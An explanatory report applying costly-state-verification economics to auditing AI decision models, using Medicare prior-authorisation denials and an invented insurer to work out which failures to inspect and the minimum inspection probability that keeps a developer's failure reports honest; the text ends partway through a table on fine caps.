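# Costly state verification and AI audits: which failures a limited inspection budget should examine

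## The auditor's problem and the theory behind it

Costly state verification is a branch of economic theory about contracts in which one party knows a fact and the other can learn it only by paying for a check. Economists first used it to study loans and insurance. A borrower knows what his project earned, and a policyholder knows what a fire destroyed. The lender or insurer must decide which claims to accept and which to investigate. Later work applies the same reasoning to pollution standards, tax relief and welfare benefits.

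A regulator who audits an AI model faces a similar problem. The developer (here, the company that builds and runs the model) has the logs, test results and complaints, so it usually knows more than any outsider about where the model fails. The regulator can learn more by paying experts to redo decisions the model has already made, but experts are slow and expensive, so they will never review most decisions. Some of the model's errors also make the developer money, which gives it little reason to look for them and even less to report them.

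American health insurance had this problem before AI was involved. In Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide the coverage of Medicare, the federal programme that mainly serves older people. They receive a fixed amount per patient, so they keep the money when they refuse a treatment. For *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), the HHS Office of Inspector General, the US health department's internal watchdog, drew 500 denials at random from the nearly 283,000 that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019. It set aside 70 that fell outside the study and had billing specialists review the other 430, along with physicians where medical need was at issue. It estimated that 13% of the refused requests for advance approval and 18% of the refused bills met Medicare's coverage rules. The report was not about AI, and the errors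 came from clinical criteria that Medicare's rules do not contain, demands for needless paperwork, reviewers who overlooked documents and badly programmed claims systems.

Technology companies now do similar reviews for traditional Medicare. Under a pilot called WISeR, which began in six states in January 2026, they decide whether requests for more than a dozen procedures meet the coverage rules, and CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, invited them to use AI. Under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, they receive a share of the savings when they deny a request. CMS withholds or takes back that payment if an appeal succeeds. It also audits the companies and pays them less for inaccurate decisions, so they earn the most from a wrongful denial when nobody contests it and no audit finds it. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, published in Newsweek, that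 between January and March CMS wrote to four of the six contractors about backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of denials that it questioned.

### Why debts and insurance policies are simple

The theory goes back to *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979), which addresses why many real contracts are simpler than economic theory implied they should be. The theory implied that people gain from contracts whose payments vary with whatever happens, because such contracts spread risk. Yet firms issue bonds that pay a fixed sum however well the project goes, and individuals buy insurance that leaves small losses uncovered.

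His answer was the cost of finding out what happened. Suppose a lender funds a project in exchange for half of its earnings (the numbers here are invented). If the project earns 240, the lender should get 120. But only the borrower sees the earnings, so he can report 80 and hand over 40. The lender therefore has to audit him every year, good or bad. If the borrower instead owes a fixed debt of 110, he gains nothing by reporting 150 when he earned 240, since he owes 110 either way. He can reduce his payment only by saying he cannot pay the full debt, so the lender needs to audit only when he says that. A deductible similarly reduces inspections in insurance. The policyholder receives nothing for losses below a certain amount, so he files no claim for them and the insurer doesn't have to send an assessor.

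Gale and Hellwig (1985), in *Incentive-Compatible Debt Contracts*, likewise found that the standard debt contract is best in a simple model of borrowing and lending. Townsend showed that random audits can improve on that contract, which matters for how often an auditor has to inspect.

The loan example illustrates most of the terms needed to describe an AI audit. The *state* is what one party knows, in this case how much the project earned. The *report* is what that party tells the other, and an *inspection* is a paid check that should reveal the truth. An *audit rule* sets the probability that a given report or case leads to an inspection. In a debt contract, the rule is to inspect every declared bankruptcy and nothing else.

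In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) study audit rules that set a separate audit probability for each possible report. One of their examples is Supplemental Security Income, a US benefit open only to applicants who declare less than $2,000 in countable assets. The agency cannot verify every declaration, so it has to choose which brackets of declared assets to check and how often. Das and colleagues also distinguish an agency that can buy any number of checks at a price per check from one that has a fixed number of checks. An AI auditor with a small expert staff usually has a fixed number of inspections, which is its *audit budget*.

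The budget can be far too small for the job. *The Verification Tax* (2026) considers a medical imaging model that errs 5% of the time and a patient population with ten demographic groups, the smallest of which makes up 5% of patients. To certify that the model's stated confidence matches its accuracy to within two percentage points in every group, an auditor would need 1.25 million expert-labelled cases, but only about 700,000 exist.

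An audit rule is useful only if a truthful report leaves the informed party at least as well off as any false one. This condition is the *honesty constraint*. Economists call it incentive compatibility, and Townsend calls a contract that meets it "consistent". The debt of 110 meets it. Suppose an audit costs the borrower 10. If his project earned only 60, he declares bankruptcy, pays the 10 and hands over the remaining 50, which is less than the 110 he would otherwise owe. If it earned 240 and he declares bankruptcy anyway, the audit reveals the true earnings and he still owes 110, so lying leaves him 10 worse off.

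This all assumes that the lender will carry out the audit. Once the rule works, every borrower who declares bankruptcy is telling the truth, so an audit will find nothing new and the lender could save money by skipping it. Borrowers can work that out too, and then the threat of an audit no longer deters them from lying. *Commitment* is the ability to carry out the announced audit rule even when an inspection no longer seems worth its cost. Townsend took commitment for granted, since his two parties fix the contract before anyone knows the state.

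A regulator may be unable to commit to an inspection policy. Ahmadzadeh (2026), in *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment*, models a regulator that sets pollution standards for a firm whose technology it cannot see, and lists some reasons why such a regulator might not keep its word. Courts have trouble telling whether someone broke a promise, especially a promise to inspect with a certain probability. Politicians may also pressure the regulator. A reputation for consistency can help where the regulator deals with many firms, or with the same firm repeatedly. Khalil (1997), in *Auditing Without Commitment*, found that the probability of an audit is higher when the principal, the party who sets the terms, cannot commit to auditing.

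An AI auditor whose reviews for the year are already paid for saves less by skipping them. It is more likely to be tempted to drop the dull reviews it promised and review areas where it already suspects trouble instead.

### Putting a developer in the borrower's place

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) treats the regulator as a designer of rules and the model providers as agents with private information. This is the standard set-up of mechanism design, the branch of economics that seeks rules under which self-interested people bring about a chosen outcome. Costly state verification adds a cost for checking the private information. The loan example then maps onto an AI audit as follows.

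| | Loan | AI audit |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows the state | Borrower | Developer |
| Who pays to learn it | Lender | Regulator |
| State | The project's return | The failure pattern: how often, and in which cases, the model fails |
| Report | "I can pay" or "I cannot" | What the developer tells the regulator about the model's failures |
| Inspection | Bankruptcy audit | Expert review of a case the model has decided |

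In costly state verification, the borrower triggers the audit by declaring that he cannot repay. AI developers seldom ask for an audit, so someone else has to pick the cases. A regulator may hire or license an outside firm to do this, and the firm's interests can differ from the regulator's. This report treats the auditor and the regulator as one party until the section on legal powers.

The motive also changes a little. A borrower who lies wants to keep cash. *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* instead models an informed party who knows which action is best but is biased towards a higher one. An insurer that can tell which claims are valid but is biased towards refusing them looks more like that party than like the borrower.

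Townsend proved his results for a single uncertain return that one party always knows and an audit always reveals. None of these conditions is certain to hold for an AI model, so each application of his results to AI models is an inference that needs its own support.

The state is the part of Townsend's theory that applies least well to AI audits. In the theory, it is a project's return, a single number that one audit can establish. In an AI audit, it is the model's failure pattern, a function that assigns a chance of error to every kind of case the model might meet. Reviewing one insurance claim settles that claim and gives a little evidence about similar ones. A developer can therefore report a true overall error rate even though the rate for a small group of patients is much higher. Townsend also assumed that both parties knew beforehand how likely each return was. Nobody knows these probabilities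 for a newly deployed model, and some of its failures may be of a kind that no one has thought to describe.

Inspections can also go wrong. In Townsend's model, an audit reveals the state "without error". The HHS Inspector General's reviewers had only the records that the insurers sent them, and had to rely on their own clinical judgement. When a physician thought that an insurer had refused necessary care, a panel of three discussed the case until they agreed. Their conclusion was better evidence than the insurer's decision, but it was still an expert opinion. The rules were also sometimes unclear. One insurer refused a CT scan because the patient had not first had an X-ray. The physicians found the scan medically necessary, and Medicare's coverage rule for CT scans requires no earlier test. But CMS lets insurers add their own clinical criteria if these do not contradict Medicare's rules,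 and its guidance did not make clear whether requiring an X-ray first would contradict them. The Inspector General's office could not determine whether CMS would allow such a denial.

The developer may not know the state either, which I would not call a lie when it then fails to report it.

 

Townsend's borrower always knows what he earned, but a developer may not know how its system has failed. In one of the Inspector General's cases, D444, an insurer's claims system picked the wrong taxpayer number for a physical therapy provider, treated the provider as out of network and refused to pay a $108 bill. The insurer discovered the fault only after the investigators asked for the file, and then said that it might have affected 163 other payment requests. An honesty constraint can make it worthwhile for a developer to report the failures it knows about, but it can't reveal failures the developer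 has never looked for. A rule that punishes only false reports may even reward the developer for not looking.

### An insurer with 100,000 claims

The rest of this report uses an invented example. A health insurer has built its own model, which decides 100,000 claims a year, approving 70,000 and denying 30,000. The denials fall into three categories: routine claims, complex claims that depend on a long medical record, and unusual claims of a kind the model rarely processes. A category is a group of similar cases within which the auditor can sample. An error is an approval that the coverage rules forbid or a denial of a claim that they cover.

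| Category | Decisions a year | True error rate | Wrong decisions | Effect of an error on the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals | 70,000 | 2% | 1,400 | Pays a claim it did not owe |
| Routine denials | 20,000 | 2% | 400 | Saves money |
| Denials of complex claims | 8,000 | 4% | 320 | Saves money |
| Denials of unusual claims | 2,000 | 5% | 100 | Saves money |

The auditor knows how many decisions fall into each category but not the error rates. It can have experts re-decide 500 cases, or one in every 200. That is a sparse sample, though the Inspector General's was much sparser, with 500 cases out of nearly 283,000. The invented error rates are well below the 13% and 18% that the Inspector General estimated, which makes the errors harder to find.

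Over the whole year the model gets 2,220 decisions wrong, or 2.2%. Even if the insurer reported that figure honestly, the auditor couldn't tell from it that the error rate on unusual claims is more than twice as high. The largest group of victims is also not where the error rate is highest. Routine denials have the lowest error rate of any kind of denial, but they account for 400 of the 820 patients whose valid claims the model refuses.

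The insurer has good reason to find the 1,400 wrongful approvals without an auditor, because it pays for each of them. The 820 wrongful denials save it money, at least until a patient appeals. An outside auditor does not start with a table that sorts the errors this way, and has to work out from the company's business which ones it would rather leave alone. *Unpacking the Black Box* (2021) belongs to the economics of regulating algorithms, the field that deals with this problem.

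## Finding where the developer's interests depart from the public's

*Unpacking the Black Box* is a working paper by the economists Laura Blattner, Scott Nelson and Jann Spiess, last revised in May 2024, about a regulator who oversees a model too complicated to understand in full. They conclude that the regulator should examine the features of the model that best expose the conflict of interest, even when other features would better show how the model usually behaves.

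The *incentive divergence* is the difference between the model behaviour that serves the developer and the behaviour that serves the public. A hospital may profit from a model that overstates patients' risk of a heart attack, because higher risk estimates lead to more tests. A bank may profit from a model that understates the risk of its loans, because it can then borrow more.

### A regulator who sees only a summary

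In the paper, the developer chooses a prediction function, *f*, which turns the facts of a case into a score. A lender's *f* might turn a credit history into a probability of repayment. The regulator can't read *f* itself, either because it has too many parameters or because the developer wants to keep it secret. The regulator sees only a short summary, *Ef*, which is a linear regression of the model's scores on a few variables. It gives the average change in the score associated with a change in each variable. Many models have the same summary, and the regulator can't tell them apart.

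The regulator first announces which summaries it will accept. The developer then studies its training data and picks the model it prefers among those with an acceptable summary. Nobody pays a fine or a fee.

Each party has a target score for each case, and its loss is the average squared distance between the model's scores and those targets. The developer's target is the most accurate prediction. The regulator's may differ, for example because it wants smaller differences between social groups. Blattner and colleagues also assume that the regulator knows the population as well as the developer does, which lets them isolate the effect of complexity.

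Their Proposition 1 is that the regulator ends up controlling the part of the model that the summary captures, while the developer controls the rest:

*f*(*x*) = *s*(*x*) + *r*(*x*)

Here *s*(*x*) is the summarised part, which the regulator dictates, and *r*(*x*) is the developer's favourite model minus that model's own summary. Because *r* is uncorrelated with the summary variables, the developer's loss splits into one term for *s* and another for *r*. An order that changes *s* therefore does not change the best *r*, so the developer obeys the order and gains nothing by adjusting the rest of the model to undo it.

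In one of the paper's examples, a company's hiring manager uses a model to score job applicants. The company plays the regulator's role and the manager plays the developer's. The model's only inputs are whether an applicant has a degree and whether the résumé has a gap. The manager wants to predict performance, and the company also wants to avoid scoring women lower than men.

As an invented example, suppose half the applicants have a degree, a quarter have a gap, and the two are unrelated. Gaps predict weaker performance, so the manager's model subtracts 20 points for a gap. More women than men have gaps, so the company would rather subtract 12.

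| Applicant | Share of applicants | Manager's score | Company's preferred score | Score from a degree-only model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree, no gap | 37.5% | 65 | 63 | 60 |
| Degree, gap | 12.5% | 45 | 51 | 60 |
| No degree, no gap | 37.5% | 45 | 43 | 40 |
| No degree, gap | 12.5% | 25 | 31 | 40 |

If the summary covers degrees, the company learns that applicants with a degree average 60 points and the others 40. Its own preferred scores have the same averages, so it has no objection, and the manager keeps taking off 20 points for a gap. If the summary covers gaps, the company sees an average of 55 for applicants without a gap and 35 for those with one, but it wants 53 and 41. Once it demands those averages, the manager's best reply is to add 6 points for everyone with a gap and take 2 from everyone else, which produces exactly the scores the company prefers.

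### When a complex model is worth allowing

Some critics want regulators to permit only models that regulators can fully understand. In the paper, such a rule limits the developer to a weighted sum of a few variables. The regulator can then dictate the whole model, but the model cannot use the information in the other variables.

Theorem 1 compares the two policies. Write *D*(*x*) for the developer's target and *R*(*x*) for the regulator's. If the regulator allows any model and constrains its summary, its loss is the smallest value it can reach for

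the average of [*D*(*x*) − *R*(*x*) − *s*(*x*)]²

where *s*(*x*) is a weighted sum of the summary variables. If it permits only simple models, its loss is the smallest value it can reach for

the average of [*R*(*x*) − *s*(*x*)]²

The regulator should therefore allow the complex model when the gap between the two targets is easier to summarise than its own target is.

In the hiring example, even the uninformative summary of degrees beats a ban. Under that summary, the manager's scores differ from the company's by 2 points for applicants without a gap and by 6 for those with one, so the average squared difference is 12. Under the ban, a degree-only model's scores differ by 3 and 9 points, so the average squared difference is 27. The ban is better only if the manager deducts more than 24 points for a gap, twice the deduction the company wants.

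By Theorem 2, the best summary variables minimize the first of those two averages, so they describe the difference between *D* and *R*. Standard tools for explaining models are instead designed to describe *D* as fully as possible. Blattner and colleagues call the first kind of summary "targeted" and the second "agnostic" (here, "general"). In the hiring example, degrees account for more of the variation in the manager's scores than gaps do, so a general summary would cover degrees and miss the disagreement.

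The rule is simpler when the regulator cares about differences between groups. The regulator should then pick the variables that best predict which group a person belongs to, even if they predict the outcome poorly. If the developer's data record group membership, the regulator can set each group's average score and leave the rest of the model alone.

### A test on credit files

Blattner and colleagues tested both theorems on about 300,000 credit files of people who opened a credit card in 2012. They built a lender's model from 518 variables using boosted trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The model predicted whether a borrower would avoid default for two years, and the lender approved everyone whose predicted chance was at least 85%. The lender wanted only accuracy, while the regulator also wanted minority and non-minority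 applicants to receive similar scores and could constrain a summary of five variables. The economists inferred minority status from names and addresses.

| Model | Approval gap (percentage points) | Gap in average score (points out of 100) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, no constraint | 4.55 | 10.1 | 0.0934 |
| Complex, general summary | 0.87 | 4.6 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted summary | 0.04 | 4.0 | 0.1031 |
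| Simple, lender's choice | 1.79 | 6.2 | 0.1103 |
| Simple, regulator's choice | 1.00 | 3.5 | 0.1142 |

The approval gap is how much more often the lender approves non-minority applicants than minority applicants. It almost disappears with the targeted summary, but most of the reduction comes from constraining any summary, targeted or not. The two groups' average scores still differ by 4.0 points, compared with 0.9 in the complex model the regulator would have built. A lender with a different cut-off could therefore still have a noticeable approval gap.

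In their introduction, the economists write that a very simple model reduces the gap "by only 1.0 percentage points". In their results, it reduces the gap *to* 1.0 point if the regulator chooses the simple model and to 1.8 if the lender does. The simple models therefore remove more than half of the gap, and the main argument against them is that they predict less well.

Even that case depends on defining a simple model as one with only five variables. A linear model with all 518 had an error of 0.0959, close to the 0.0934 of the boosted trees, so most of the lost accuracy comes from dropping variables. The targeted summary also reduces accuracy, raising the lender's error to 0.1031, the same error the economists got by predicting repayment from a commercial credit score alone.

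The economists simulated the regulation using real files and calculated the lender's response to each constraint from Proposition 1, so the test can't show whether an actual lender would look for a way around a constraint.

In a second test, the regulator worried about a recession. The economists added 50,000 people whom card issuers had rejected, and assumed that all of them would default in a recession and none otherwise. Targeting the summary hardly helped. The error in a recession was 0.1778 with no constraint, 0.1564 with a general summary and 0.1555 with a targeted one. The variables that predict ordinary defaults also predict who would default in a recession, so the two summaries contained similar information. They differed more in the minority test, where the general summary relied more on missed payments and the targeted one relied more on measures of access to credit, such as a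 borrower's average card limit.

Targeting thus helps most when the parties disagree about something other than what mainly determines the model's scores. Similarly, if an insurer's profitable errors tended to occur in the same kinds of cases as its costly ones, an auditor would gain little by looking for the profitable ones separately.

### When the parties agree about every case

The hiring manager and the company want different scores for the same applicant. Blattner and colleagues call this *model shift*. Under *covariate shift*, the parties want the same score for every individual but care about different populations. In their example, a hospital buys a model for deciding which patients to test for a disease. The vendor tuned the model to its own sample of patients, but the hospital treats a different mix.

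This difference does no harm if the model is flexible enough to give each type of patient the best available prediction without making predictions for another type worse. The vendor and hospital would then choose the same model. A simple model has to trade off accuracy between types of patient. If it can use blood pressure but not an earlier heart diagnosis, its best prediction for people with high blood pressure depends on what share of them also have a heart condition, and that share differs between the two populations. So under pure covariate shift, the regulator should leave the model unrestricted, and the regulator's choice of summary makes no difference.

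An auditor should rely on this exception cautiously. It requires that every type of patient the hospital treats also occurs in the vendor's population, and it ignores the difficulty of learning from limited data. Real models often do worst on cases they have rarely seen. The invented insurer's model gets 5% of its unusual denials wrong. The insurer may agree with the regulator about the right answer to every one of them, but it has to pay for the extra examples and expert labels that would improve the model, so the two may still disagree about how much to spend. Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2024) note in *Regulating Algorithms* that a firm and its regulator may want to spend different amounts on data that represent the real population well.

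### From choosing variables to choosing cases

Theorem 2 identifies which variables a regulator should summarise, but an auditor with 500 expert reviews has to decide which cases to read. Gillis and colleagues picture the data as a table with a row for each case and a column for each variable. A summary examines the model's behaviour on a few columns, while a "stress test", which runs the model on chosen test data, examines its behaviour on a few rows. They suggest that a stress test may work better when a handful of examples best captures the disagreement. They leave open how often to audit a firm and how to target the audits, so the advice to sample cases where interests diverge is an inference from their work and needs several further assumptions.

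The regulator in *Unpacking the Black Box* knows what score it wants for every case but can't see the model. An insurance auditor, by contrast, can see that the model denied a claim but needs an expert to find out whether the denial was wrong. Since each review settles only one claim, the auditor has to draw claims at random within a category and treat the reviewed claims as representative of that category.

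The developer in the paper also builds exactly the model it wants, without mistakes, so the regulator can safely ignore any part on which they agree. But the hypothetical insurer wrongly approves 1,400 claims that it would rather have refused. An auditor who skips approvals is trusting the insurer to find those errors, and the insurer may not be able to, even though it has a motive.

The auditor must also be able to tell which cases to suspect before inspecting them. Denials are easy to identify from the decision itself. If the insurer instead saved money by approving a cheaper treatment than the one the patient needed, the suspect cases would be much harder to identify, because they would be among the approvals and look the same on the surface as correct ones.

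Finally, errors found in a review must have consequences. In the paper, the developer can't deploy a model whose summary the regulator rejects. A review of past decisions has no such automatic effect, so the regulator needs the power to order a correction or impose a penalty.

If these conditions hold, there is a good argument for *targeted inspection*, inspecting the cases where the auditor expects incentive divergence to show. The public gains the full value of a correction when a review finds an error the developer would have left alone, but gains only a little time when the developer would have found and fixed the error anyway. A random sample does not account for this difference and would use about 350 of the 500 reviews on approvals, although the best split also depends on how common and how harmful each kind of error is.

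### What the regulator has to know beforehand

One objection is that the auditor can't target a divergence it doesn't know about. Theorem 2 assumes that the regulator knows the population and both targets. Blattner and colleagues relax this assumption slightly and conclude that a regulator with only a belief about the population should choose the summary it expects to capture the divergence best. In the 2021 version of *Unpacking the Black Box*, the regulator doesn't know which developers have misaligned interests, but it knows what a misaligned developer would want.

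Having a wrong idea can do more harm than having none. Suppose the company in the hiring example suspects that the manager overrates degrees. It asks for a summary of degrees, sees the averages of 60 and 40 it hoped for, and concludes that the model is fine.

Gillis and colleagues give a similar example, in which a lender can choose a risky lending rule, a conservative one or an imprecise one. The lender likes the risky rule best. The regulator wants the risky rule in good times and the conservative rule in bad times, and neither party wants the imprecise rule. If the regulator's tool can only sort the rules into two groups, and does so by overall similarity, it may put the risky and conservative rules together. The regulator then can't tell whether the lender used the risky rule in bad times, which is the only choice they disagree on. A tool that separates the risky rule from the other two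 would be enough to detect that choice.

Punishing bad outcomes, whatever caused them, may not solve the problem, because outcomes depend partly on luck. In the lending example, the lender's data sometimes show that a downturn is certain and otherwise suggest that good times are likely. If the regulator imposes a heavy penalty whenever risky lending meets a downturn, the lender chooses the conservative rule every time, even when its data favour the risky one. On the payoff scale that Gillis and colleagues invented, the regulator gets 2 with this penalty, the same as with no regulation, and the lender's expected profit falls from 4 to 2.5. A lighter penalty would work better, but the regulator would need to get its size right.

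The regulator does better if it uses the bad outcome as a reason to investigate. If a downturn follows risky lending, the regulator pays a cost *c* to check what the lender's data showed when the lender chose the rule, and punishes the lender only if the data already pointed to the downturn. The lender then chooses as the regulator would like. The regulator has to investigate only a quarter of the time, when risky lending is followed by a downturn that the data did not point to, so its expected payoff is 2.75 − *c*/4.

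A health regulator that fined insurers for high denial rates would have the same problem. It would punish an insurer that happened to receive many invalid claims, and any insurer could avoid the fine by paying claims it should refuse. A high denial rate is more useful as a reason to examine the insurer's denials.

An auditor can also manage by knowing only who gains from each kind of error, rather than the developer's target score for every case, as Theorem 2 assumes. Contracts and payment rules often show who gains, as CMS's published terms for its WISeR contractors do.

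### Who pays, who notices and who would fix it

An auditor can therefore begin by listing the kinds of error the model could make and asking, for each one, who is harmed by it, who would notice it, and whether the developer already has reason to fix it. These questions go beyond what Blattner and colleagues prove, but, like a targeted summary, they help find where the developer's interests depart from the public's. For the invented insurer, the answers are as follows.

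| Kind of error | Who pays for it | Who would notice it | Does the insurer have reason to fix it? | Priority for inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful approval | The insurer | The insurer, if it checks its payments | Yes | Low |
| Wrongful denial of a routine claim | The patient or the provider | The patient or the provider, since the rules are fairly simple | Mainly if someone appeals | Medium |
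| Wrongful denial of a complex claim | The patient or the provider | A doctor who reads the whole medical record | Little | High |
| Wrongful denial of an unusual claim | The patient or the provider | Few people, since there are few similar claims to compare it with | Little, and better data would cost money | High |

The auditor can fill in this table without knowing the error rates, but it does need to know how the business works, including the contract terms, which can change the answers. If the insurer only administered a health plan that an employer paid for, a wrongful approval would cost the employer, and the insurer would have much less reason to look for one. Some wrongful denials cost the insurer money later. A patient who can't get a cheap treatment now may need an expensive one next year, and the insurer will pay for it if the patient is still a customer. The auditor could list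 such denials separately and give them a lower priority.

An appeal can shift the loss from a wrongful denial from the patient to the insurer, so it matters who notices the error. A patient always knows about a denial but may not know that it was wrong. The patient or a billing clerk can often check the rule for a routine claim, but the mistake in a complex claim may lie in one line of a long medical record, and the patient may trust the decision. Even a mistake that is easy to spot can go uncorrected when the sum is small, as with the $108 physical therapy bill in Medicare Advantage.

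The third question is needed because whoever pays for an error won't always fix it. An insurer that loses $50 on each wrongful approval of a certain kind won't spend $200 to find each one. Those errors would remain, but the regulator may not want to spend $200 on each of them either. The auditor should worry more if wrongful approvals also hurt patients, for instance by exposing them to surgery they didn't need. The insurer would still weigh only its own $50 loss, so its interests would diverge from the public's even though it pays for the error.

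The procedure covers only the kinds of error that someone thought to list. An auditor who listed approvals and denials as in the table would give approvals a low priority and would probably miss an insurer that approved cheaper treatments than its patients needed.

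## How likely an inspection must be to keep reports honest

An auditor who knows which errors a developer would rather hide must still decide how often to look for them. If inspections are too rare, the developer does better by reporting that its model seldom fails, even when that is false. Inspecting more often than necessary wastes reviews the auditor could use elsewhere. Economists studying loans and taxes derived a formula for the lowest inspection probability that keeps reports honest. They started from Townsend's loan contracts, in which an audit is either certain or ruled out.

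### Which reports a contract leaves unchecked

In Townsend's model, a contract [*g*, *S*] has two parts. The function *g*(*y*) is the amount the borrower pays the lender when the project earns *y*, and *S* is the set of earnings that lead to an audit. The borrower and lender agree on both before the project earns anything. The borrower then sees what he earned and announces whether there will be an audit. If there is one, the lender learns *y*, and the borrower pays *g*(*y*) plus the cost of the audit. If there is none, the borrower can pay any amount that the contract allows for some unaudited level of earnings, so he pays the smallest.

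By Lemma 2.1, such a contract keeps the borrower honest exactly when it meets two conditions. Outside *S*, the payment must be a constant, *C*, like the fixed debt of 110, because the borrower would never pay more than the smallest unaudited amount. Inside *S*, the payment plus the cost of the audit must be less than *C*. If a borrower who earned 130 had to pay 105 after an audit that cost him 10, he would rather pay the 110 and avoid the audit.

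The lemma does not specify which earnings to audit. Under Propositions 3.1 and 3.2, the best contract audits all earnings below some cut-off and none above it. An audit is useful only because it lets the borrower pay less than *C*. Townsend assumes that the borrower dislikes risk, so this relief is worth most to him when he has earned little, and the contract therefore audits low earnings. Proposition 3.1 covers audits whose cost rises with the amount of relief, while Proposition 3.2 covers audits with a fixed cost and assumes that the lender is indifferent to risk. The cut-off depends on the cost of audits; in one of Townsend's examples, the contract audits every level of earnings if audits are free, and almost none as their cost approaches the whole value of the relief.

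A developer that reports few failures owes less, because it has to repair less and compensate fewer people. A clean report therefore corresponds to a declared bankruptcy in Townsend's model, and clean reports are the ones to inspect. A regulator that investigated only the developers who admitted failures would miss those who profit by hiding them. Applying the model this way is an inference, because a developer, unlike Townsend's borrower, can be candid about one kind of failure and silent about another. The auditor therefore has to look for parts of the report that are suspiciously clean.

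### Why a random check can be enough

Auditing every bankruptcy is more than is needed to deter lying, as Townsend showed with a project that has only two possible returns. Suppose the earlier loan, with its debt of 110 and audit cost of 10, funds a project that earns either 240 or 60, and that a borrower caught lying in an audit loses everything instead of still owing only the 110.

If the project earns 60, the borrower hands over 50 after paying for the audit, as before. If it earns 240 and he says so, he keeps 130. If he instead claims that it earned 60, he hands over 50 and keeps 190 if he isn't audited, but keeps nothing if he is. With an audit probability of π, lying leaves him with (1 − π) × 190 on average, which is less than 130 when π exceeds 60/190, or about 32%.

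The lender can therefore audit one bankruptcy in three and still get honest reports. He receives the same payments as before, and the honest borrower with 60 is better off because he saves the 10 whenever there is no audit. Townsend wrote that this result "limits the force" of his own findings about debt contracts.

A lower audit probability than this calculation suggests is enough to keep a risk-averse borrower honest. Townsend pointed out that if the borrower's fear of ending up with nothing is unlimited, the lender can set the audit probability as close to zero as it likes, but not at zero. Much of the economics of crime reaches a similar conclusion, that fines should be as high as possible and detection as rare as possible (see Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde, 1986, *The Tax Compliance Game*).

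Townsend could say little about projects with more than two possible returns, but he conjectured that the audit probability should never rise as reported earnings rise. In *Samurai Accountant*, Border and Sobel (1987) proved a similar result for an authority that demands payment from people whose wealth it can't see, when both sides are indifferent to risk and the authority never pays anyone on balance. In an efficient scheme, people who report less wealth are more likely to be audited. Border and Sobel also reported in an earlier working paper, *A Theory of Auditing and Plunder* (1985), that the best schemes generally audit at random and give rebates for telling the truth.

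Kattwinkel and Preusser (2025), in *Tight Samurai Accountant*, restate the theory in a way that makes both findings easier to follow. A person with wealth *x* makes an advance payment *y*, which proves that he has at least that much. The authority audits with probability *a*(*y*), and if it finds that he has more, it takes everything. Suppose he is supposed to end up paying *λ*(*x*) and considers handing over a smaller amount *y* instead. He loses *x* if an audit follows and *y* if it doesn't, so honesty is at least as good for him if

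*a*(*y*) × *x* + (1 − *a*(*y*)) × *y* ≥ *λ*(*x*)

which rearranges to

*a*(*y*) ≥ (*λ*(*x*) − *y*) / (*x* − *y*)

The numerator is what he saves by lying, and the denominator is what he has left to lose. The authority must audit a payment of *y* with the highest such probability among everyone who might be tempted to pay *y*. In the loan example, *x* is 240 and *λ*(*x*) is 110, so a payment of 50 requires an audit probability of 60/190, the same 32% as before. A payment of 80 requires only 30/160, or 19%, because the borrower saves less by paying 80 instead of 110.

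The formula also shows why an ordinary debt contract can't use random audits. Suppose the project might also earn 100. A borrower who owes 110 and earned 100 keeps nothing if he is honest. If he claims to have earned 60, he keeps 50 when there is no audit, and an audit can't leave him with less than nothing. Any chance of avoiding an audit therefore makes the lie worthwhile, so the lender has to audit every time. Kattwinkel and Preusser show that an efficient scheme avoids random audits only if its payments are those of a debt contract.

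A rebate solves this by giving the honest person something to lose. Kattwinkel and Preusser also find that the authority should first reward people whom it audited and found honest, and should give a rebate to unaudited people only when it can't increase the first rebate any further. This is because a liar who escapes an audit collects the rebate for unaudited people, but no liar collects the rebate for passing an audit. Under very general conditions, random audits combined with rewards for the honest are also best for redistributing income or insuring losses.

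A regulator could reward honesty by lowering the supervision fee of a developer whose report passes an inspection. Lowering the fee for every developer that reports few failures would be a mistake, because it would increase the gain from a false report.

These arguments support random audits only when the audit rule depends on what people report. Reinganum and Wilde (1985), in *Income Tax Compliance in a Principal-Agent Framework*, compared a rule that audits everyone who reports income below a cut-off with the standard assumption that everyone faces the same audit probability. The cut-off rule never did worse, and when taxes and fines are lump sums, it was also the cheapest way to make everyone report truthfully.

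### The minimum inspection probability

An AI auditor can use the same reasoning with three quantities. Let *g* be the developer's gain from a false report, *F* the fine it pays if an inspection exposes the report, and *p* the probability of an inspection. Assume for now that the developer knows about its failures, that an inspection always reveals the truth, and that the developer cares only about its average profit.

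If the developer keeps the gain even when an inspection exposes it, a false report is worth *g* − *pF* on average. An honest report is at least as good when

*p* ≥ *g* / *F*

If the developer has to give up the gain as well as pay the fine, it enjoys *g* only when no inspection takes place. The false report is then worth (1 − *p*)*g* − *pF*, and an honest report is at least as good when

*p* ≥ *g* / (*g* + *F*)

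Suppose the invented insurer would save $2 million a year by concealing its wrongful denials, and the fine for a false report is $8 million. The minimum inspection probability is 2/8, or 25%, if the insurer keeps the $2 million, and 2/10, or 20%, if the regulator makes it pay the claims it wrongly refused. The loan example follows the second formula. The borrower gains 60 by lying. If he lies and is audited, he loses that gain and the 130 he would have kept by being honest, so the minimum is 60/190, again 32%.

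These percentages are the chance that someone checks the report and establishes whether it is true. The share of the insurer's 100,000 decisions that experts must reread is a separate figure, which depends on how many cases it takes to expose a false report.

### What a cap on the fine does

The auditor can lower *p* only by raising *F*. Das and colleagues prove a version of this trade-off for an agency that audits many applicants. If the penalty doubles, the agency can halve its audit probability and save on audits without changing how applicants behave. *Optimal Fines and Auditing When Wealth is Costly to Observe* finds the same relationship for offenders who pretend to be too poor to pay a fine, where the best penalty for the lie is the original fine divided by the audit probability. If an AI auditor's budget allowed only a 5% chance of checking the insurer's report, a $2 million gain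 would require a fine of $40 million.

The law usually limits fines to less than that, and a cap raises the probability the auditor needs.

| Largest fine allowed | Minimum probability if the insurer keeps its $2 million gain | Minimum probability if it gives up the gain |
|---|---|---|
| $40 million | 5% | 4.8% |
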